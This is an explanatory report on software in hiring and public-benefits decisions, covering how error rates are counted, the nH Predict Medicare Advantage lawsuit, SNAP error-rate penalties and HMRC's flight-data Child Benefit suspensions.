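# Automated hiring and benefits decisions: unsuitable tools, error rates and human over-reliance

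## How software takes part in hiring and benefits decisions

In automated hiring and benefits decisions, software does some or all of the work of assessing a person. Employers use it to sort applicants and reject some of them. Governments use it to work out who qualifies for help with food, health care or lost wages, how much each person should get, and whose claim needs further review. The software can be a simple online form that ends the application when someone ticks "no", or an AI model that reads a whole case file.

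Online job boards made it easy to apply for many jobs at once, and employers responded to the growing number of applicants by using applicant tracking software to organise CVs, according to Liu, Eaton and colleagues in *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past examples, came later. Benefits agencies also have heavy caseloads. In the United States these are about to get heavier, because Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and SNAP (food assistance) face stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027. States are already using AI for some of this work, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

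### A job application, from posting to rejection

Software can affect hiring before anyone applies. Sourcing tools search professional networks and social media for people who seem to match a vacancy, and the employer approaches those people. People the search doesn't pick out may never hear of the job.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to employers about how they handle job applications. Its *Key findings* describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. An employer with that many applicants can start with "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or the qualifications the job requires. Anyone who answers "no" is filtered out immediately. At the company described, everyone who meets the basic requirements takes a software-scored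 assessment of personality traits that the company considers desirable.

Other employers use software to score CVs, written answers, computer games or interview transcripts. Some tools evaluate the language and tone of a video interview to predict personality, though the ICO came across no employer using AI to detect emotions from video. The software may then combine each candidate's scores into a single number and rank the candidates. A hiring manager views the ranking on a dashboard and chooses who goes forward, or candidates go forward automatically if they reach a cut-off score. Software can also send the rejection email, so an applicant who did badly in the assessment may have been filtered, scored and rejected without any human involvement.

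### A benefit claim, from application to suspension

Each US state runs SNAP under the federal Food and Nutrition Service (FNS). A claim starts with a form, which may be partly automated. FNS mentions forms that use fixed logic to skip irrelevant questions or flag answers that may affect eligibility. Scanners turn the applicant's documents into text. FNS had approved such scanning by early 2024, along with chatbots for applicants' questions and bots that help prepare the paperwork, as Route Fifty reported in *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states* (2024).

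The agency then checks the answers against other records. Michigan tells applicants that it may do this, and a mismatch can flag the claim for a caseworker. Eligibility software compares the household's income with the legal limit and calculates the payment. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), Michigan also uses AI in its determinations, through a "case reader" that runs on Google Vertex AI, a commercial platform for building AI applications.

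Agencies keep checking a benefits claim after approving it, which is the main difference from a job application. Claimants must periodically prove that they are still eligible, new records keep coming in, and the agency may score claims to choose which ones to investigate. Any of these steps can lead to a review or a suspension. Axios notes that even slightly different incomes on two aid applications can push people out of programmes for which they qualify. A tool that makes few mistakes per check can still wrongly flag many eligible people over several years of checks.

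### Four kinds of system

The simplest kind of decision software is a rule engine, which applies written eligibility rules without learning from data. For example, it might compare a claimant's income with the limit for a household of three and return a yes or a no. Kill questions, which disqualify job applicants who give certain answers, work the same way. A rule engine gives the same result for the same inputs, so its mistakes come from a badly written rule or wrong information about the person.

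Data matching compares records from two or more databases to find people whose details disagree. An agency might compare the earnings on a claim with the wages an employer reported to the tax office. The comparison shows only that the records disagree. Either record may be wrong, or both may be right but cover different months, so somebody still has to find out why they differ.

A risk score is a number, usually learned from past cases, that estimates how likely a case is to involve error or fraud. The agency gives a program thousands of old claims, marked according to whether investigators found a problem, and the program identifies the features that were more common in the problem claims. A new claim with many of those features gets a high score. Hiring tools use the same technique. A vendor can compare old applications with the later performance of the people hired, then score new applicants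 by their resemblance to the successful hires. A score can be no more reliable than the past judgments it is based on. If past investigators mostly looked at one neighbourhood, the program will give higher scores to new claims from that neighbourhood.

Large language models (LLMs) are general-purpose AI models trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People can use one without first writing rules or collecting old cases. For example, a recruiter can paste in a CV and a job description and ask how well they fit. Axios reports that New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

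Commercial products often combine several tools. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring systems whose parser (the part that extracts facts from a CV), ranking model and cut-off come from different suppliers. A parser that shows no bias by itself can still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking model and cut-off. Testing each part separately would miss this, and the employer usually cannot inspect how the parts work.

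### Who decides, and who sees the case

How much harm a score does depends on how people use it. In some cases the system decides alone. The ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment work gives the UK legal definition of such a decision as one that has no meaningful human involvement and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Kill questions fall outside this definition. The ICO reasons that software enforcing a fixed rule does not consider or evaluate anything, so its output is not a "decision", even though the applicant is still rejected.

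In another arrangement, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides. For example, a caseworker reviews a flagged file and decides whether to agree with the flag. This protects the claimant only to the extent that the caseworker has the time and information to disagree and is not too prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other available information.

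The system may also determine which cases a person sees. A recruiter or investigator then makes real decisions about the cases the software puts forward, but none about the rest. Employers who spoke to the ICO generally said that managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. Yet the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, so the score in effect decided the outcome for those candidates.

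As an invented example, suppose that managers at the company with 10,000 applications read only the 500 with the highest scores, and that 400 of those applicants are suitable. The managers can see the 100 mistakes, and will probably conclude that the tool is right 80% of the time. But if 5% of the other 9,500 applicants were also suitable, the company has made 475 wrongful rejections, turning away more qualified applicants than the managers found in the top group. Nobody at the company will see these mistakes, and the applicants won't know about them either, because a rejection email looks the same whether or not it was deserved.

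When investigators use a risk score to choose which benefits claims to examine, they can clear honest claimants whom the score wrongly flagged. But they don't see incorrect payments, including underpayments, among the claims they never open.

Such errors can also lead to more errors. Liu and colleagues describe the final hiring decision as feedback from which the tool keeps learning. But the employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, so the tool gets no data showing that the rejection was a mistake. The obvious remedy is for staff to read a random sample of the applications the software screened out, but this takes up staff time that the employer bought the software to save.

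### What "not designed for the task" covers

Some of these tools do jobs they were not built for. The mismatch can lie in the data, the formula or the model, and finding each kind requires a different check.

Data collected for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. Medicaid and SNAP both check whether a person has complied with programme requirements, but Medicaid checks the period before the application and SNAP the period after it, an expert told StateScoop. A state that reuses an accurate record from one programme can therefore get the wrong result in the other. Hiring has the same problem in a less visible form, because developers often reuse datasets without knowing much about the choices that went into them, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out.

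An employer or agency can also take a formula fitted to one group of people, where it may work well, and apply it to a different group. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a hiring system trained on one company's data that shows bias when a second company with different applicants uses it. The new user may be unable to notice the problem. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care Medicaid recipients could get, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for over a year and a half Arkansas had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically."

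General-purpose models lack validation for the particular decision. A score is valid if it measures or predicts what is at issue, such as job performance or entitlement under the rules. An LLM will produce a fluent assessment of a CV or a case file even if nobody has compared such assessments with how the hires later performed, or with correctly decided claims. This matters more when a model judges a claim than when it helps a claimant fill in a form, because the claimant can spot a mistake in the form but may see only the result of the judgment.

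Good results in a tool's original setting are not evidence of how well it will work in a new one. A borrowed tool may still work well, and even a tool made for the purpose can work poorly.

### How widely employers and agencies use these tools

There is no good official figure for the use of AI in hiring. The closest US figure comes from a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. The abstract lists sales and marketing, strategy and IT as the most common uses but gives no figure for recruitment.

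Estimates of this kind vary widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18% of firms with 78% in another survey, which weights by employment. Weighting explains only part of that gap, because the Census Bureau's weighted figure is 32%. The rest presumably comes from differences in the samples and the questions.

In the United States, SHRM, a professional body for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. It found that 39% had AI somewhere in their HR work, rising to 60% in the largest organisations, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. Much of the recruiting use is routine, such as extracting data from CVs and scheduling interviews, so 27% is not the share of employers that let AI reject applicants. *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports modest use among New Jersey employers, highest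 in finding candidates, and more for non-managerial jobs than for managerial ones. In Britain, the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* from the CIPD, the professional body for HR there, calls the adoption of many recruitment technologies "fairly limited".

Surveys by companies that sell help with CVs give much higher figures. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a MyPerfectResume survey of 1,000 US hiring managers. A Resume Genius survey put the share at nearly 80%, but only 6% of the managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. These surveys may well include managers who have only tried out a chatbot, whom SHRM's figures would not count. The companies also benefit when job seekers worry about AI in hiring.

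It is even harder to establish how often software decides alone. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 41% of businesses that handle digital data used AI, and 5% of those AI users (8% of the large ones) reported tools that make decisions without human involvement. The 5% figure covers every kind of decision and leaves out businesses that use rule engines but no AI. It also depends on businesses recognising when their tools decide alone, which they may not. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on talks with over 30 employers up to January 2026, concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, and that many of those did not think they were. The employers were volunteers, so this gives no national rate, but it suggests that 5% is too low.

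Employers who have the tools mostly like them. Those in the ICO's study reported faster hiring and better retention. In the 2023 survey reported in *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, 76% of organisations with at least one AI hiring tool agreed that such tools speed up recruitment, 70% that they make it more consistent, and 46% that they reduce bias. These are opinions, and 56% of SHRM's respondents said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

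No one seems to have counted the benefits agencies that use such tools. Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, judges in its *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) that most US states are at an early stage with AI and that very few have fully built it into their core operations. Axios reports that Florida's lawmakers have put an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget. Older software, though, has long had a large part in these decisions. An FNS official told Route Fifty in 2024 that the bots states had begun asking to use in SNAP were not much different from the eligibility systems many agencies already had, some of which could do more.

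## How error rates are counted

Very different error rates for the same system can all be correct, because they may be shares of different totals, such as all the cases the system handled, the cases it flagged, or the decisions people appealed. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the total and which mistakes were counted.

### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose an agency uses software to check benefit claims for fraud. The software either flags a claim or clears it, and the claim is either fraudulent or honest, which gives four possible outcomes.

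| | Fraudulent claim | Honest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | True positive | False positive |
| Software clears it | False negative | True negative |

"Positive" just means a flag. A false positive is an honest claimant whom the software flags, and a false negative is a fraud that it misses. Three rates follow from the table:

- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of honest claims that the software flags.
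- False negative rate = false negatives ÷ (false negatives + true positives). This is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses.
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). This is the share of flags that are correct.

The false positive rate is the chance that an honest claimant will be flagged. A caseworker reviewing a flagged file needs the precision, which is the chance that the flag is correct. People often confuse the two.

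Hiring software usually looks for suitable applicants, so a positive is a promising candidate and a wrongful rejection is a false negative. The invented employer from the previous section found 400 suitable people among the 500 applications its managers read, and missed another 475 among the rest. The tool's precision is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. Its false negative rate is 475 ÷ 875, so it screened out 54% of the suitable applicants.

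### Why most flags can be wrong

Fraud-detection software can classify most claims correctly even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to check 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The software flags 80% of the 200 fraudulent claims, or 160, and misses the other 40. It clears 95% of the 9,800 honest claims but wrongly flags the other 5%, or 490. Only 160 of its 650 flags are correct, so about three in four are wrong.

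This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, and a small share of a very large group can be more people than a large share of a small one. If the base rate (here, the share of all claims that are fraudulent) changes, the precision changes too, even though the software is the same:

| Base rate of fraud | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
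| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

The general formula is precision = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of frauds caught and *f* is the false positive rate. With this software, more than half of flags are right only if the base rate is above about 6%.

A vendor could easily get the result in the 50% row by testing its software on old files of which half were fraudulent. It could then truthfully advertise 94% precision, but an agency that ran the software on all its claims would get 25%.

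When fraud is rare, catching more of it barely improves precision. If the software in the example caught every fraudulent claim, precision would rise only from 25% to 29%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 40%, but most flags would still be wrong.

A tool with low precision can still be useful. An investigator who picked claims at random would find fraud in 2% of them, so the flags make each hour of investigation about 12 times as productive. Whether 25% precision is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It may be fine if a caseworker makes a phone call, but if the agency stops payments before investigating, 490 honest people lose their money for a while.

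For the same reason, the total amount of money flagged can overstate the amount of fraud. In May 2026 the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, reported that an analysis of data from 29 state agencies had identified at least $3 billion a year of potential fraud, waste and abuse (USDA, 2026). The department was still verifying the flags with the states, so their precision was unknown and the confirmed total could be much lower.

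### The same mistakes divided by different totals

The agency in the example could truthfully report several error rates. The software made 530 mistakes in 10,000 claims (490 false positives and 40 missed frauds), so its overall error rate is 5.3%. Software that never flagged anyone would have a lower error rate, 2%, because its only mistakes would be 200 missed frauds. A critic could divide the 490 wrong flags by the total of 650 flags and report an error rate of 75%.

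Other error rates come from reviews of past cases. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan reviewed 22,000 fraud findings by MiDAS, its unemployment fraud system, and that 93% were wrong. The 93% is a share of those findings, not of all claims. Such a rate applies to unreviewed findings only if the reviewed ones resemble them. A random sample would, but an agency that reviewed the weakest cases first would find a higher error rate than in the rest.

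Appeals are even less like a random sample, because the people affected choose whether to appeal. Suppose that 49 of the 490 honest claimants appeal, along with 5 of the 160 fraudulent ones, who have less to gain from a review. If the appeal body decides every case correctly, it will reverse 49 of the 54 appealed flags, or 91%, even though only 75% of all flags were wrong.

### The 90% figure for nH Predict

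The best-known error rate based on appeals comes from a lawsuit over the use of nH Predict in Medicare Advantage. These are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. The tool, developed by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, forecasts how much care patients will need after they leave hospital. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate the length of stay and a discharge date.

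In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care after about 19 days. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company overrides doctors with a model that it knows has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base that rate on the claim that appeals reverse over 90% of denials, which they make "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but doesn't know first-hand. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed by an expanded group of plaintiffs, repeats the claim and adds that appeals reverse over 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance.

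The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both of their figures were right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The 0.2% figure is doubtful because the study they cite covered Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that insurers made nearly 50 million decisions in 2023 on whether to authorise care and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. That comes to roughly 307,000 reversals, or 80% of appealed denials, 10% of all denials and 0.6% of all decisions.

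Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to about 98%, because the 2.8 million denials that nobody appealed could in principle all have been right or all have been wrong. The share is probably below 80%, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so there were probably many mistakes among the 2.8 million.

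The outcome of an appeal is also imperfect evidence of whether a particular denial was wrong. An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor sent in records that were missing the first time. If an appeal fails, the denial counts as correct even if it was wrong. UnitedHealth rejected Lokken's first appeal, so the denial at the centre of the lawsuit would have counted as correct at that stage.

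The reversal rate also measures the insurer's decisions rather than the tool's forecasts. Optum, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, says nH Predict is "a guide" and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Testing the forecasts would require comparing the predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need, including patients whose care the insurer kept funding. Even that comparison could mislead if, as the plaintiffs allege, naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days. The forecasts would then look accurate simply because payment stopped around the predicted date.

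UnitedHealth denies the allegations. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), the 90% figure appears to relate to market-wide data that includes other companies' plans.

No court has decided who is right about the figure. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven counts because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). By August, when the company asked to add a new defence about government-approved insurance rates, nobody had given a deposition about the facts, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The plaintiffs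 opposed the request a week later (*Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). They have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An insurer could estimate its true error rate by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Measuring errors is harder for an employer, which never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and so has no count of false negatives or true negatives.

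Suppose a company hires 100 of 10,000 applicants and 80 of them do well. Its records don't show how many of the 9,900 rejected applicants would also have done well. If 1% would have, the company turned away 99 good workers and its false negative rate is 55%. If 10% would have, it turned away 990 and the rate is 93%.

A high false negative rate doesn't prove that the tool is bad. With 100 places to fill, the company had to turn away some good people whatever method it used. It would want to know whether another 100 applicants would have done better than the ones it chose, but it can't tell that from its records either.

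Missing outcomes also make it harder to study whether scores predict performance. Researchers usually have performance data only for the people an employer hired, most of whom had high scores. The link between score and performance tends to look weaker among people with similar scores than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore often adjust validity coefficients, which measure that link, using assumptions about the applicants who weren't hired.

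The direct way to find out how many rejected applicants would have done well is to hire some people at random from below the cut-off and see how they perform. Few employers would want to do this, because they expect those people to do worse, and a small number of hires would give only a rough estimate. Having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected applications is cheaper, but it shows only how often the recruiters disagree with the tool, and the recruiters may be wrong too.

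Errors are easier to count in benefits decisions than in hiring. Reviewers can check a family's March income in June, even if the agency denied the claim. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how federal and state teams review a random sample of unemployment insurance eligibility decisions every quarter. SNAP has its own quality checks, which produce separate error rates for payments and for denials.

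### What the SNAP payment error rate leaves out

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national payment error rate for SNAP was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, down slightly from 10.93% the year before. The rate is the percentage of benefit dollars that states overpaid or underpaid, mostly because of mistakes, as Lieb (2026) explains in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*. Because it measures dollars, the rate doesn't mean that one household in ten got the wrong amount.

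The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. If a state pays out $1,000 but gives one family $50 too much and another $50 too little, the error rate is 10%, even though the state spent the right total. USDA described the 2025 errors as over $10 billion in waste, according to the trade publication Payments Dive, but that sum includes money the government owed families and didn't spend.

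The food stamp error rate doesn't measure fraud, as USDA (2025) acknowledged when it published the previous year's figure. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) reports that the administration has nevertheless described the errors as fraud, waste and abuse, which anti-hunger groups call misleading.

The payment error rate excludes families that the state wrongly turns away, because there is no payment to check. These mistakes are included in the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which covers decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. The national CAPER was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program: Case and Procedural Error Rates* (2025). South Dakota had the lowest rate, at 7.07%, and Georgia the highest, at 82.30%. California's rate was 39.84% and Texas's was 66.47%.

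The CAPER counts procedural errors as well as wrong decisions, so these figures don't mean that 44% of the families turned away were eligible. A correct denial counts as an error if the state's notice gives the wrong reason. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. If their figure is the CAPER rounded up, as seems likely, it probably overstates the share of eligible families among those denied. The published national table doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so readers can't use it to work out the size of any overstatement.

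The 43.81% figure is a share of decisions to withhold benefits, while the payment error rate is a share of the money paid, so comparing them does not show which problem is worse.

### What the cost-sharing rule rewards

USDA evaluates states on payment accuracy, the CAPER and how quickly they process applications, according to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*. A 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, added a much larger financial penalty for payment errors alone. The federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 a state will pay 5% of the cost if its payment error rate is from 6% to just under 8%, 10% if it is from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. States with the very highest rates get extra time before they have to pay.

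Nine states already have error rates low enough to be sure of owing nothing in the first year, according to Lieb, and the others have another year to lower theirs. Blake cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states could have to contribute based on their 2025 rates.

The penalty can give states an incentive to demand more paperwork, as an invented example shows. A state pays 1,000 households $200 each, or $200,000, and makes $16,000 in payment errors, a rate of 8%. At that rate it would owe 10% of the benefits, or $20,000. Half of the $16,000 involves 100 households whose earnings change from week to week, so caseworkers often get their benefits wrong. If the state demanded more paperwork and those households dropped out, its errors would fall to $8,000 out of $180,000, or 4.4%, and it would owe nothing, even if all 100 were entitled to help.

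The CAPER might not count the loss. If the state properly requested the documents and a family missed the deadline, the denial can be correct under the rules although the family was eligible. A family that gives up before applying doesn't appear in either measure. Even if the CAPER rose, the state would not have to pay a larger share of the benefits as a result.

The rule does reward some improvements that help claimants. Underpayments count as errors, so a state that stops underpaying families lowers its rate. Better forms and better-trained caseworkers would also reduce mistakes without turning anyone away, and software such as Michigan's AI case reader might too. But a state that judged the software only by the payment error rate couldn't tell whether the software was correcting payments or discouraging eligible families.

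It is too early to know how states will respond. SNAP enrolment has fallen since the law passed, but the law also tightened eligibility, so the fall isn't evidence that states are turning away difficult cases to lower their error rates. The 2025 rates cover October 2024 to September 2025, before the coordinated efforts to reduce errors that states launched after the law passed, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data*.

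## Benefits decisions based on data and formulas made for other purposes

The UK's tax authority used flight records to find parents who had emigrated, and Australia's government used annual tax figures to calculate fortnightly debts. A flight booking shows that someone planned a trip, and a tax record shows what they earned in a year, but neither shows whether they qualified for a benefit in a particular week. Arkansas used a formula made for comparing the cost of patients' care to decide how many hours of help each person got.

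### Flight records and Child Benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Most claimants have to live in the UK, but they don't have to confirm this regularly. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC could keep receiving payments for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in Child Benefit cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending. Claims from people who have moved abroad are a common cause. These figures come from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

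To find these claimants, HMRC used travel data from the Home Office, the department responsible for borders. Airlines must send the Home Office their passengers' details before international flights. The data record who intended to travel, so someone who cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. The Home Office doesn't collect border control data on people leaving the UK, and its records of people arriving aren't on the systems it uses for sharing data.

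A flight record therefore does not prove that a claim is invalid. The claim is invalid only if the passenger also boarded the plane, stayed away, and moved abroad for good instead of taking a long trip. Even then, some people can claim from abroad, such as government employees posted overseas. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not establish residency without further enquiries.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It gave the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. After removing 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death, HMRC investigated the other 4,183. Experienced staff searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which holds employees' pay and tax records, for signs that they had kept working in the UK. This cleared 527 people, who continued to receive their payments.

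HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 families and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them ineligible, which is 61% of the enquiries it opened and 54% of the matches it investigated. So even in the pilot, HMRC temporarily stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families.

### The check that HMRC dropped

HMRC began the full scheme in August 2025 and had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October. This time it didn't check PAYE records first. Tomlinson (2026), the Treasury minister responsible, told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC removed the check to streamline the process and expected to look at employment during the enquiry instead. The National Audit Office says HMRC removed it because the experienced staff it had planned to use weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced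 them. Operational and policy staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. No senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme.

The Home Office data also now covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about absences that had ended before their child was born.

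Claimants who had apparently travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page, 73-question form that HMRC had not tested. They had a month to send evidence such as bank statements, return tickets, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. HMRC believes that most of the claimants were in this group.

Some claimants had never left the UK. *'Deeply troubling'*, a report by The Detail, the news site that first exposed the problem, describes a woman who lost her benefit over a trip to Norway that she had cancelled, and a single parent in Yorkshire who had supposedly moved to Spain but didn't have a passport. In Northern Ireland, many people fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, crossing a land border where nobody records their return. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland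 claimants in the scheme, or 90%, turned out to be eligible.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not automate these decisions, because a member of staff suspended each payment. But staff were no longer instructed to search the tax records that HMRC already held. They could also have compared the child's date of birth with the dates of the absence, or written to the family before suspending the payment.

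HMRC brought back a simpler version of the PAYE check in late October 2025, which had restored payments to 5,327 people by mid-November. The stricter check in the pilot cleared 13% of matches, which would have been about 3,000 people in the rollout. Keeping either check would therefore have spared roughly 3,000 to 5,300 families. At least 8,800 other eligible families would still have lost their payments temporarily, partly because PAYE doesn't cover self-employed people. HMRC's decision to suspend payments before asking questions affected more eligible families than its decision to drop the check.

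### Why fewer cases were ineligible than in the pilot

The National Audit Office found that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated in the rollout were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. Both percentages include the people whom PAYE checks cleared, so the timing of those checks can't explain the difference.

HMRC says this is because it made eligibility easier to prove. After the problems emerged, it let claimants confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. Some ineligible people may have kept their benefit this way, in which case 38% is too low. Under the simpler PAYE check, HMRC also decided doubtful cases in claimants' favour. The longer period of travel data may have contributed too, by bringing in families who had been abroad years earlier and since returned.

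But some of the people HMRC counted as ineligible may have been entitled to the money. HMRC ends a claim if the claimant doesn't reply. In January 2026 it had about 5,600 open cases in which claimants had not responded to letters or calls, and it presumed that they had left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Many probably had, but a parent might also ignore the letter because it looks like a scam, as the woman in Yorkshire did until her money stopped. In the pilot, claimants later overturned about 14% of the findings that they were ineligible, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

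### Why the share of eligible families kept changing

HMRC first reported that 15% of the families were eligible, then 63%, then 71%, and the National Audit Office later reported 59%. All of these are shares of the same 23,794 suspended claims. They differ because HMRC was still working through the cases and because it miscounted some of them. Marks published corrected monthly figures in September 2026:

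| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, in the corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | 2,500 (11%) |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 (45%) |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | 12,800 (54%) |
| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 14,100 (59%) |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | |

The 15% was the share of families HMRC had cleared so far. At the end of October, HMRC had barely started making decisions, and most of the other 85% were still waiting. The figure was a minimum, not the scheme's error rate.

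A month later, the PAYE checks and phone calls had cleared thousands more people, and the reported share jumped to 63%, with 7,781 cases still open. The correct share for November was 45%. HMRC had included people it had assessed but never opened a case against, according to a summary of its March 2026 letter in the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The 63% figure is close to the final result only by coincidence, because the miscount raised it while the unfinished cases lowered it.

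HMRC also finished the two kinds of case at different speeds. Someone with a job in the UK could be back on benefit within weeks, while HMRC had to wait for people who didn't answer. Only 8% of the closed cases were ineligible by the end of December, but 41% were by the end of February, after HMRC had closed most of the rest. Critics correctly pointed out in December that HMRC had found only 4.3% of the families ineligible, but that figure was little help in predicting how the cases still open would end.

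The 59% dates from April 2026, when only 3% of cases were unresolved. It combines the 37% whom HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry with the 22% whom it removed because of their PAYE records. The National Audit Office said in a press release that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments, which seems to count only the 37%. The 22% also had their payments suspended, so the full number is more than 14,000.

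### The savings and the restart

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, before costs. It had expected £128 million in the first year, but it opened fewer enquiries than planned and found fewer ineligible claims. The £60 million is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. Child Benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £1,400 a year, so the savings presumably include several years of payments that HMRC thinks it would otherwise have made.

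Based on the pilot, HMRC had predicted gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 minimum the government usually expects. HMRC has not yet added the cost of putting things right, which included answering over 22,500 calls. Compensation was a very small part of that cost, totalling £3,200 for 51 people by April 2026. Marks now expects the five-year savings to be lower than predicted.

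The scheme resumed in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. HMRC again checks PAYE records first, uses ferry and Channel Tunnel data as well as flights, and leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. Families now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. This delay protects eligible people who are missing from every database, but only if they answer the letter.

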